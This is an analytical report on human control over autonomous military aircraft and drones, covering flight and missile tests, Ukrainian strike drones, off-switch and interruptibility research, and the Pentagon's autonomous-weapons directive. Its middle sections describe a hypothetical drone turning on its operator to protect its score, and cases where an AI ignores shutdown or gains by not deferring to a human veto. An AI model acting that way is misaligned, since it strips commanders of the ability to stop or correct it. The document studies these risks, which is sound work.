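The Swiss experiments had no human supervisor, though Selmonaj and colleagues plan to let human pilots fly with and against their agents. The US Air Force has tested AI control in a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, which is a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments. According to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, it began flying dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023, in a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported in 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights.

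Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the jet in May 2024 while the AI chased a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). He said afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight was weak evidence for that trust, because everyone knew which aircraft was the target, so it did not test whether the software can tell who should be attacked.

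In April 2026 the X-62A flew 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights. The AI used data from a real infrared sensor to steer the X-62A into position, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had typically given such software simulated target data, which is much cleaner. A safety pilot is aboard every flight because Air Force procedures require it and in case someone has to take over, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

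A safety pilot is about as well placed to use a veto as anyone could be. Like a captain standing beside a warfare officer, the pilot is there with the agent and can intervene without a radio link. But the veto covers only the flying. The aircraft released no weapons in the intercepts, so nobody had to authorise a release.

### Who authorised the missile shots

Uncrewed wingmen, which the US Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft, are jets without a cockpit that are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Turkey's Kızılelma is a similar uncrewed combat jet. Four of these aircraft launched air-to-air missiles in tests between November 2025 and November 2026.

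| Test | Aircraft | Who authorised the release |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kızılelma, Turkey | Unclear from public accounts |
| December 2025 | MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Australia | An operator aboard an E-7A radar plane |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A, United States | A human operator, reportedly on the ground |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A, United States | A human operator, under the programme's rules |

Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* reports that the Turkish jet hit a jet-powered target drone off the Black Sea coast. Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Kızılelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike* (2025) reports that the jet's manufacturer, Baykar, said it had independently used the missile against a target beyond its operator's line of sight. "Independently" could mean that the aircraft decided to fire, or only that it used its own radar,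 without help from another plane, while a remote operator gave the order.

Australia's test has the clearest chain of authority. According to Boeing (2025), which builds the MQ-28, an operator on the E-7A took charge of the uncrewed jet once it was airborne. A crewed F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed that the missile destroyed the target. Identifying the target, authorising the shot and firing were divided among three aircraft, much as American air-defence doctrine separates those jobs on the ground. The operator could also see the shared track, which the commander in Bahrain did not have in 1988.

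Boeing still calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". Under the Pentagon's definitions it looks semi-autonomous, provided the operator selected that particular target.

In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force's YFQ-44A fired an inert missile at a target that existed only as data (Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The service's own release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". But it also quotes General Dale White, who manages the programme, saying that the aircraft can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements are true if the operator orders each shot and the software handles the steps around it. If the operator only sets the parameters and the aircraft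 may attack anything within them, the operator has delegated the decision in advance.

New Atlas's *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* supports the first reading for this test. It reports that the software found the target, locked on and plotted an intercept, and that the computer released the missile after a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire. The programme forbids autonomous weapon release, but the Pentagon's directive contains no general ban, so New Atlas overstates the rule when it attributes it to American protocol.

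The YFQ-42A fired from an internal weapons bay four months later. According to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), the Air Force said earlier tests had checked that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that both American wingmen were due to take part in a December exercise and that the service wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032.

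In each American test, a single uncrewed aircraft took a shot that its operators had planned for months. A fighter pilot in combat may have to supervise several uncrewed wingmen while flying a jet and avoiding missiles. That pilot would have much less time to consider each request to fire, and would be tempted to give the wingmen wider parameters.

### Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London a story about a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone missed out on points whenever the operator said no, and it turned against the operator.

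News outlets reported this as a simulation that the Air Force had run. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment that the Air Force had never tested. It therefore doesn't show how any actual drone behaves, but the scoring problem it describes is real.

If there are 10 sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three of the attacks, the drone scores 70 instead of 100. The score doesn't depend on whether the operator was right, because a site next to a crowded hospital is worth the same 10 points as one in the desert. Designers could add a large penalty for harming the operator, but each veto would still lower the score by 10 points.

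Software trained with a reward of this kind would interfere with the veto only if it had some means of affecting it and discovered that means in training or by planning. The Swiss dogfighting policies could do neither, because they choose only control settings and cannon fire, and their simulator does not represent a supervisor. The worry applies to more general agents that plan using a model of the world that includes their own chain of command.

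### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. Their only change to Hamilton's set-up was that the machine, instead of having a fixed score, tries to maximise what the human values and is uncertain what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human block it.

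Suppose an armed drone has found a target. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the shot is good and worth +10 to its commander, and a 20 per cent chance that the shot is bad and worth −20. Holding fire is worth 0. If the drone acts alone, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4.

If it defers to a perfect supervisor, who allows every good shot and blocks every bad one, the value is

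0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring gains 4, the expected harm of the bad shots. The result holds for any probabilities and payoffs. A perfect supervisor allows every good shot and vetoes every bad one, for a payoff of zero, so deferring is never worse than acting or holding fire. It is strictly better whenever the drone assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. If the drone assigns no probability to a bad outcome, deferring gains nothing over firing.

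Now suppose the supervisor blocks 40 per cent of good shots and misses 30 per cent of bad ones. (The West Point cadets rejected correct advice about as often when it contradicted them, so this is not absurdly pessimistic.) Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.3 × (−20) = 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6.

The supervisor prevents harm worth 2.8 but blocks good shots worth 3.2. Deferring is therefore worth less than the 4 from acting alone, and the agent no longer has an incentive to defer.

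The drone's gain from such a supervisor depends on how uncertain the drone is about the shot. The next table keeps the same payoffs and error rates and changes only the chance that the shot is bad.

| Chance that the shot is bad | Drone decides alone | Defers to perfect supervisor | Defers to fallible supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 (fires) | 10 | 6 |
| 5% | 8.5 (fires) | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 4 (fires) | 8 | 3.6 |
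| 30% | 1 (fires) | 7 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 0 (holds) | 6 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0 (holds) | 4 | −1.2 |

With the fallible supervisor, the drone does best to defer only when the chance of a bad shot is between about 22 and 50 per cent. Below that range it does better by firing, and above it by holding fire without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found that the more mistakes the human makes, the more uncertain the machine has to be before deferring is worthwhile. Better target recognition would therefore weaken the incentive to defer, unless supervisors improved as well.

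The game also assumes that the supervisor always answers. Suppose the perfect supervisor answers only 40 per cent of requests, at the original odds. If silence means hold, as under approval, deferring is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting alone. If silence means fire, as under a veto, deferring is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6. A drone built this way would therefore have a reason to accept a busy supervisor's veto but not an approval rule, even though the veto would let through 60 per cent of the bad shots and approval would let through none.

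### Why the result may not carry over

The whole game depends on the assumption that the machine pursues the human's real preferences, but Hamilton's drone pursued points. No one knows how to write down everything a commander cares about, and a reward for destroying targets leaves out most of it, so the game would not describe a drone trained on such a reward.

A machine with the right goal can still be wrong about the odds. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which a machine with mistaken beliefs about human preferences ignores an instruction to shut down. Suppose the drone thinks that 1 per cent of its shots are bad when the true figure is 20 per cent. It would then value firing at 9.7 and deferring to a perfect supervisor at 9.9, so losing more than 0.2 by waiting would lead it to fire, although the supervisor's veto is really worth 4. The drone has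 the least incentive to defer when the commander most needs the veto, because it cannot tell a confident mistake from well-founded confidence.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the opposite danger, that a robot that follows every order can do worse than one that works out what the person wants, because people give mistaken orders. But if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, it may disobey when it should not. For a weapon, wrongly disobeying is usually worse than following a mistaken order. Air-defence crews have to stop when they hear "cease fire" even if they think the officer is mistaken, and few armies would buy a missile launcher that estimated how often the officer is wrong before obeying.

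*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine that can see things its supervisor can't may do better by not deferring, even if the supervisor is perfectly rational and has the same goals. Suppose the supervisor's blurred picture suggests an even chance that the target is civilian. With the payoffs above, the average value of firing is −5, so the supervisor rightly says no. If the drone has a second sensor that shows the target is a missile launcher, firing is worth 10, while asking is worth 0 because the supervisor will refuse. Sending the supervisor the sensor's full output would remove the conflict, but a partial report may not, and the paper describes cases in which limited communication made the machine defer less.

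The mathematics still holds despite these objections. The game gives a good reason to build machines that remain unsure about what people want, but it does not justify a commander in relying on that uncertainty instead of a switch the machine cannot affect.

### Learning while people interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) deals with a different problem, in which a machine learns the wrong lesson from being stopped. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, more usefully, fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and carry it in.

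Suppose, using invented numbers, that outdoor work is worth 10 a day and indoor work 6, and that it rains on half of all days. If the robot has gone outside on a rainy day, it earns nothing. Outdoor work then earns it 5 a day on average, so a robot that learns from what it actually receives will come to prefer staying indoors. The person wanted only to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to avoid the place where people interrupt it.

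Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, even when interrupted, its behaviour converges on what would be best if nobody ever interrupted. Such a robot in the example would keep going outside. Whether an agent has this property can depend on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. If the person forces the robot indoors, the estimate still uses the better action the robot could have taken, so the interruption doesn't distort it. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually came next, even if it was forced, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change.

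The proof for Q-learning assumes that there are a finite number of situations and that the agent can observe each one fully. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely. People may interrupt it more and more often, as long as it keeps getting chances to learn what would have happened without the interruptions. The guarantee applies only to what the agent has learned after unlimited experience, and a drone with a few thousand flights may still be far from that point.

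The Q-learning result doesn't cover the Swiss dogfighting agents. Like Sarsa, their training methods use the actions that the current policy takes, so interruptions during training could bias what the agents learn. But the researchers froze the low-level policies before training the commander, and a frozen policy can't learn from a veto. If an air force also froze its agents before using them in combat, vetoes could bias them only if developers later retrained them on recordings of that combat.

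An agent that ignores interruptions loses the useful information they can carry. If a supervisor vetoes a shot because the target is an ambulance, the veto itself would not teach a safely interruptible drone to leave ambulances alone, so its designers would have to penalise such shots separately. An agent that learns as if nobody will ever stop it also has no incentive to keep the stopping mechanism working. *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) had raised a similar problem, finding that agents designed to be indifferent to shutdown need not protect the shutdown button.

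Interruptions are harder to handle when several agents learn at once. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when agents learn separately, interrupting one changes what the others experience. The conditions that protect agents who learn from one another's actions are then not enough. The paper's remedy is for the agents to detect interruptions and discard the affected experience. For a formation of wingmen, that would mean marking every vetoed shot in the training data, including in the records of aircraft whose own shots were not vetoed.

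## Attack drones in Ukraine that lose their radio link

An operator can call off a drone's attack only while connected to the drone. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between small attack drones and their pilots, and some drones now carry software that finishes the attack after the link is lost. The last human decision then comes earlier, when the pilot picks the target or even before the drone takes off.

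### The pilot's last decision

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that carries explosives and sends live video to its pilot. While the radio link works, the pilot can turn the drone away until just before impact. But the link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone gets close to enemy jammers or drops behind trees and buildings that block the signal.

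Terminal guidance lets software fly this last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv of a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot selected an old car moving along a dirt road, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock and let go of the control stick. The drone then steered itself to the car. This model's software takes over for the last 500 metres.

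Near the border village of Borysivka, a Ukrainian crew used a similar drone, called Bumblebee, against a warehouse where they believed Russian drone operators were hiding. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. The navigator compared the Bumblebee's video with a digital map, and the pilot locked on to the building and switched control to the software, which steered the drone but played no part in judging who was inside. The link failed near the ground, but the drone still hit the outer wall, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

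Better software lets the pilot hand control to the drone sooner. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the range of target recognition has increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at a hypothetical 25 metres a second would hit its target 12, 40 or 80 seconds after locking on at those distances. If the link fails immediately after the lock, nobody can veto the attack during that time, even if a child walks up to the target.

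Armies have a strong reason to accept this. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), summarising the CSIS research, reports that software guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones can then do the work of eight or nine.

### From a chosen target to a free choice

Drones that attack without a link differ in how much people settle beforehand.

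| Level | What people choose | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | A particular target | The path to it |
| Search by type | An area and the types of target | Which object to attack |
| Independent selection | At most, where to send the drone | What to attack among whatever it finds |

Ukraine's Hornet drones appear to work at the middle level. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence-intelligence company Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Brown does not say whether an operator confirms each target. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so either someone confirms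 each target or a search for listed types of vehicle counts as a human choice under the rules.

The best-known claim that drones selected their own targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. Ten of its quadcopters reportedly flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The drones had no video feed or other connection, so nobody could veto an attack. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* says the company has not repeated the trial. The account depends on the company's own claims, and people still chose the area.

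### What Spiderweb and the V2U show

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, in an operation called Spiderweb. Footage of the control screens shows ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and the pilots apparently flew the drones from far away through Russian mobile phone networks. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) matched videos to satellite images and concluded that the attack destroyed 12 aircraft. Ukraine said it had hit more than 40.

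The SBU also said that some drones used AI to continue along a preplanned route after losing their signal, and that their warheads went off on reaching a designated target. That is possible, but CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* found no public confirmation of AI-assisted autonomous strikes, and CEPA, another research institute, found no direct evidence that machine vision guided the final dives. ArduPilot can follow a programmed route without recognising anything, so a drone that kept flying after losing its signal did not necessarily use AI.

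Even if the SBU's account is right, people had picked the targets. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, told UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, that each operator had been assigned a specific aircraft and had a model of the terrain and the route. Spiderweb therefore counts as terminal guidance at most. Just Security goes further and says that the drones could identify and prioritise targets themselves.

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian military intelligence says has been in combat since February 2025. The agency took one apart and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*). It also assessed that the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground (International Business Times, *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three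 Ukrainians*). The claim that the V2U also selects and attacks targets without an operator is harder to check, because the computer could have been matching terrain, recognising vehicles or doing both.

Investigators have better evidence about a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The drone had no antenna, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that it could have been following a preset route rather than choosing its own target. The stronger evidence is unencrypted code that Ukrainian specialists say listed the kinds of object to attack. Reporters saw the computers in two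 drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the reading of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side.

This drone was searching for a type of object at a place people had chosen, although news reports called it fully autonomous. It struck a wall after failing to clear an apartment building, so the deaths probably resulted from a flying error rather than a bad choice of target by the software. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The drone had no control link for defenders to jam. Zaporizhzhia now props plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

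### How common each level is

Published figures do not separate attacks by level. In 2024, Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, or one in 200 of the roughly two million produced. The share has probably grown since. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, said Ukraine would make more than seven million FPV drones this year, but did not say how many would have guidance software (Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*). Dozens of Ukrainian units use his company's drone. Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. As of January 2026, most drones were still flown entirely by people, and these caused most of the casualties.

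The evidence for searches by type is weaker. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that AI helps to select or recognise targets in practically every long-range attack on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian drone units show publicly, but the units choose which attacks to show. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July, has also described tests in occupied Crimea of a system that attacks fuel stores and military equipment by itself.

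Ukraine's defence ministry counted 200,218 successful drone strikes in June 2026 (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). That is about 6,700 a day, so even a method used in only one strike in 100 would account for about 67 strikes a day.

Many units also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones. These unwind a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so the enemy has no signal to jam. The pilot can keep control until impact unless the cable breaks, but no drone can trail a cable for the 100 miles that a Hornet flies. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), though the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces.

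### Three ways to set authority before the link fails

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, would make a drone's autonomy depend on its location. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Carey calls human approval of every attack "effectively dead". The National Guard's cables suggest this is an exaggeration, though Carey does make an exception for them. Carey's narrower claim, that approval cannot be the main safeguard where jamming regularly makes it impossible, is more persuasive.

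Under this proposal, testers certify how well each system performs each kind of task, and commanders divide the battlefield into cells, each with a risk level, a ceiling on autonomy and a time limit. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably certified drone could attack a defined type of target by itself. Near a hospital, only a more highly certified system could choose targets, and any other would need an operator. The drone carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary without receiving a message. Armies already use "kill boxes", areas opened to attack for a set period, and Carey would add a limit on autonomy. If an attack went wrong, investigators could ask who had drawn the cell, when, and on what information.

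In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, argues that the check on whether a drone may fire should sit outside its AI model, preferably in hardware the model cannot control, so that an enemy who fools the model does not automatically get past the check. Before a high-stakes action, the drone would pause for a fixed time and abort if authorisation did not arrive. How much it may do alone would depend on the stakes. It could move or collect data freely but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings.

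This separation offers less protection against a mistaken target. An outside check can verify the time, the position or a commander's code without the model. But if it relies on the model to identify a tank, it will repeat the model's mistake.

Oktenli's August article, also for the Modern War Institute, is about how a drone should regain a permission it has lost. If a drone may attack only while its position fix is good, and jamming makes the fix alternate between one good second and one bad one, a simple rule would give the permission back every other second, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". The remedy is to withdraw a permission at once but return it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, a second source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. The permission would also lapse if the evidence behind it changed, for example if the drone began tracking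 a different object.

A third proposal, from The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, would use the Army's weapons control statuses. A commander could set weapons tight or weapons free for autonomous attacks on warships in the Taiwan Strait, where *Machines Under Command* predicts little civilian traffic during a war. In central Tehran, the status would be weapons hold, and a person would have to authorise each attack. The status would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from everyone else, and a named officer would be responsible for it.

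These familiar terms do not transfer perfectly to attack drones. The self-defence exception under weapons hold makes little sense for a drone that destroys itself when it attacks. On land, weapons free would let a drone attack a farmer's tractor. The law of war would still protect the farmer, so the drone would need limits beyond those in the status itself.

### One flight under the three proposals

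Suppose a drone takes off at 10:00 to look for enemy armoured vehicles. It flies over an empty, enemy-held field until 10:12, then a village until 10:16, then a friendly platoon's position until 10:20. Its radio link fails at 10:10, and it then detects one armoured vehicle in each place. The vehicle at the platoon's position is friendly, but the software labels it hostile.

The commander allows autonomous attacks within the field until 10:30 and requires an operator's approval everywhere else. The field's weapons control status is weapons tight, and the other two areas are under weapons hold.

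| Vehicle | Carey's map | Oktenli's checks | Weapons control status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, 10:11 | May attack | May attack only if the rules for this type of target do not require a link | May attack if identified as hostile |
| Village, 10:14 | Holds | Waits briefly, then aborts | Holds |
| Friendly position, 10:18 | Holds | Waits briefly, then aborts | Holds |

The results in the last column depend on the drone changing status at each boundary. If the commander had set weapons tight for the whole flight and the drone kept to its last orders, as a cut-off Army crew does, it could attack in the village and then attack the friendly vehicle it had mislabelled. The drone could instead carry a map of the status for each area, but the proposal would then look much like Carey's.

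If the drone turns back over the field at 10:21, Carey's proposal doesn't make clear whether it may attack. Under one rule in the article, a drone changes its program when it crosses a line loaded before launch, so it should regain permission to attack. Under another, a drone that crosses a boundary drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation, which nobody can do without a link. The second rule is safer, but it would make a preloaded map of many cells much less useful.

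### Jamming, old maps, drift and old orders

An enemy who knows that jammed drones hold fire can protect an area by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that a drone should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It could still navigate, track a target or return to a set area, and might attack some types of target if several independent sensors on board agreed. This is sensible, but any exception that lets a jammed drone fire also allows an attack that nobody can stop.

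Slow recovery could let an enemy maintain the sanctuary with less jamming. If a drone needs five clean seconds in a row to regain permission, jamming for one second in every five would leave it only four at a time, and permission would never return. A shorter waiting period would make this harder but bring back some of the risk of restoring permission too soon. Carey's map avoids this problem for the radio link, because losing the link changes nothing in an open cell.

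Maps also go out of date. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war* (2026) reports that Russian soldiers have used infiltration tactics against Ukrainian lines. Ukrainian troops have to go after them, so a cell that was clear of friendly troops in the morning may not be by noon. Civilians move too. Carey accepts that the hard part is keeping the map accurate as the battle moves. Shorter time limits help, but a cell has to stay open long enough for the drone to reach it. At a hypothetical 100 miles an hour, a Hornet sent 100 miles would arrive with information at least an hour old. Even an up-to-date map can't stop a commander from marking a petrol station as a target.

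Even a correct map is of limited use to a drone that does not know where it is. Suppose the drone on the example flight flies at 20 metres a second and loses satellite navigation along with its link at 10:10, after which its position estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown. When it reaches the edge of the village at 10:12, it could be 48 metres from its calculated position. By 10:16 the error could be 144 metres. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for autonomous attacks in any cell where its likely error is too large. Designers could also have the drone apply the strictest rule of any cell it might be in. As the error grew, a wider strip of the field next to the village would be closed to autonomous attacks.

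Matching the ground to stored photographs, as the V2U reportedly does, can correct drift where there are landmarks. This does not protect against a large error made before launch, like the misaligned radar that Iran blamed for the shooting down of flight 752. An expert interviewed by UNN similarly warned that a system error while a drone is flying 200 kilometres on its own could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

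The hardest objection to answer is that a commander's permission can outlast the facts behind it. With terminal guidance, the gap between the pilot's last look and the impact may be less than a minute. On the example flight, if staff last checked the field at 9:30, the gap is 41 minutes when the drone finds a vehicle there. Oktenli's rule that permission should lapse when the evidence changes would help if the vehicle drove away or the camera lost track of it. The Pentagon's directive similarly requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to stop or seek further input. But a camera cannot detect some changes. The crew may have agreed by radio to surrender, or friendly soldiers may have captured the vehicle and be inside it. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire at 10:10, the drone could still attack vehicles in the field until 10:30.

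## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the rules being negotiated

A drone that attacks a vehicle after a ceasefire may still be complying with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires the drone to stop or ask an operator only when it cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended, and a drone cleared to attack a field until 10:30 is still within those limits at 10:25. This is true even if the drone loses its radio link, unless the commander made a working link one of the conditions.

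### Two versions of the directive

Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012 as deputy defence secretary, and Kathleen Hicks signed a revised version in the same post in January 2023. Several of the changes affect who may decide to fire.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints the commander intended |
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not select new targets | No separate rule |
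| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles, if they do not select people as targets | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles; all may target only equipment |
| Waiver of senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

Dropping the lost-link rule probably changed less than it seems to. In 2012 the Department of Defense made the rule a condition for avoiding senior review, so a drone that chose new targets after losing contact needed approval from senior officials. Such a drone would still need approval under the 2023 text, because in one mode it works as an autonomous weapon. But designers no longer have an explicit duty to prevent a semi-autonomous drone from choosing new targets when it loses contact, only a general duty to minimise failures, including those caused by poor communications.

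### What counts as appropriate judgment

Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the government uses the word flexibly, so the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends a drone to search a particular field for armoured vehicles during a particular half hour could meet that standard without seeing any of the vehicles it attacks.

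The directive is more specific about the operator's controls. They must show clearly which actions the operator needs to take and which the weapon will take by itself, and give a trained operator a clear way to switch functions off. Such a display might have helped the tactical director near Karbala in 2003, who ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode.

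The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop also said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", NDTV reported. The directive does not require this. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports, according to the Congressional Research Service. The official's description of current practice is also hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless "AI" excludes older automated systems. Even if the description is accurate, the department could change its practice without violating the directive.

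It is also unclear how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed one official from each of 10 military AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The directive, however, requires a monitoring plan before autonomous weapons that need senior review can be fielded.

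### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

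Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target only equipment. A new missile system like Patriot would probably qualify for the second exemption. A crewed aircraft is arguably equipment too, so the exemption could cover a system capable of mistakes like Patriot's in 2003.

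The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and munitions that an operator steers by hand. An American version of Ukraine's fibre-optic drones would presumably be exempt as long as the pilot flew it all the way to the target.

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public record doesn't show whether the services had developed no autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories or had classified weapons in ways that avoided the review. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

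This process is hard to apply to learned agents. A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. Smaller software changes still need testing. But the directive also requires designers to show they can reprogram the software quickly. If an enemy starts hiding propane tanks behind plastic sheeting, as Zaporizhzhia has done, a drone unit will want retrained software within days, and thorough testing could take longer. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review only for an urgent military need. Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about any waiver.

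### Tanks that scatter before the drones arrive

Drones sent against a particular tank formation are semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a "specific target group". The drones can stop fitting that category during a flight if the formation scatters, as in Just Security's example.

Suppose an operator sees a column of 10 tanks at 10:00 and sends a swarm of drones, which arrives at 10:20. If the column is still together, the drones attack the group the operator selected. But if the tanks scattered at 10:00 and drove at 20 kilometres an hour, each could be almost 7 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. If five tanks from another unit are also in that area, a drone that attacks the first tank it finds has a one in three chance of hitting one the operator never selected.

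The operator's selection would still apply if the drones could recognise the original 10, for instance because another aircraft had tracked them continuously. Drones that search for any tank are attacking a type of target, so on a plain reading of the definition they are working as autonomous weapons.

The directive also counts homing missiles as semi-autonomous, even when their seekers switch on in flight, and the Pentagon could cite this in reply. Crews have a realistic chance of keeping other targets out of a missile's view if it arrives within a minute or two, but their tactics would have to be extraordinarily good if it took 20 minutes.

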